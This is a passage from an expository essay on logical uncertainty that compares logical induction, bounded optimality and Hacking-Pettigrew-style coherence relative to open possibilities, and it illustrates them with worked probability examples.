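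The objection about equals therefore applies to this theory too, but it is much less damaging because a reasoner can meet a standard set by critics only slightly weaker than she is. Logical induction has no comparable result so far. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. The auction result does not fill this gap, since Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether one could modify their criterion to imply coherence as well.

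Their theory does not solve the problem of finite records. They think no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept in a bet with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent must eventually learn to bet well on the digits of π, but it may bet badly at first.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian defend a standard that can be met by reasoners with equal computing resources. A program is boundedly optimal, roughly, if it does best among the programs that a given machine can run. If there are finitely many programs and a fixed way to score them, at least one must score highest, so some program always meets the standard. The standard can also apply to a finite stretch of behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that such programs are generally hard to design, and that the approach moves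 the problem from the agent to her designer. Like the logical induction criterion, bounded optimality also depends on stipulated choices, in this case of a machine and a way to score performance.

### Coherence relative to open possibilities

In 1967, Hacking proposed relaxing the laws of probability by judging a person's coherence against what is possible for that person. A logically impossible statement can still be possible for someone who doesn't know it is false. In *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021), Richard Pettigrew develops this idea into a version of Bayesianism that permits logical ignorance.

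Suppose someone gives "1,000,001 is prime" a probability of 0.8 and "101 divides 1,000,001" a probability of 0.5. If she has not yet noticed that the two exclude each other, all four combinations of truth values are possible as far as she knows. Her probabilities are coherent, because we can give the four combinations weights that add up to 1 and produce these probabilities. Once she rules out the combination in which both are true, the two probabilities can add up to at most 1. Hers add up to 1.3, so she has to change them to stay coherent.

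The physicist Matt Leifer defended a similar view in a comment on Aaronson's post. He reads the Dutch book argument as forbidding only bets that an agent *believes* are certain to lose. Suppose someone thinks the next car she sees cannot be both red and green, so she adds the probabilities of red and green to get the probability that it is one or the other. If a red car with green racing stripes appears, she was wrong about the facts, but her probabilities were coherent. Leifer concludes that logical omniscience was never a real problem for subjective Bayesians.

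In logical induction, the possibilities still open on day $n$ are the plausible worlds. This kind of coherence would require each day's prices to form a probability distribution over that day's plausible worlds. A logical inductor need not meet this requirement on any particular day.

On the other hand, this kind of coherence permits reasoners who never learn from patterns. Consider again the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Suppose that the deductive process settles one input at a time, and that a reasoner treats the inputs as independent. She gives "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" a probability of 1 percent until its proof arrives. Her probabilities are coherent every day, and she always updates by Bayes' theorem. After a million confirmed cases, she still gives the next one a probability of 1 percent. By provability induction, a logical inductor could not go on like this.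 (The example is worked out from the definitions.)

Garrabrant and colleagues make much the same complaint about proposals like Hacking's, which relax the laws of probability until a proof arrives but leave open what the probabilities should be before then. Leifer would not count this as a defect. He holds that no situation obliges all rational agents to reason inductively, and that logical induction only identifies conditions under which an agent should reason this way about mathematics. Anyone who thinks the reasoner with a million confirmed cases is making a mistake has to reject his view and require more of her than coherence with what she has ruled out so far.

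Judging coherence by the possibilities a reasoner has left open makes the trader class and the day number unnecessary, but it does not settle how much she should have ruled out. Someone who has never looked at the last digit of 1,000,002 may leave open whether it is even, and her probabilities can still be perfectly coherent given what she has ruled out. To criticise her, we have to judge her resources and say which calculations she should have done in the time she had. Pettigrew accepts that logical ignorance is sometimes irrational and tries to say when.
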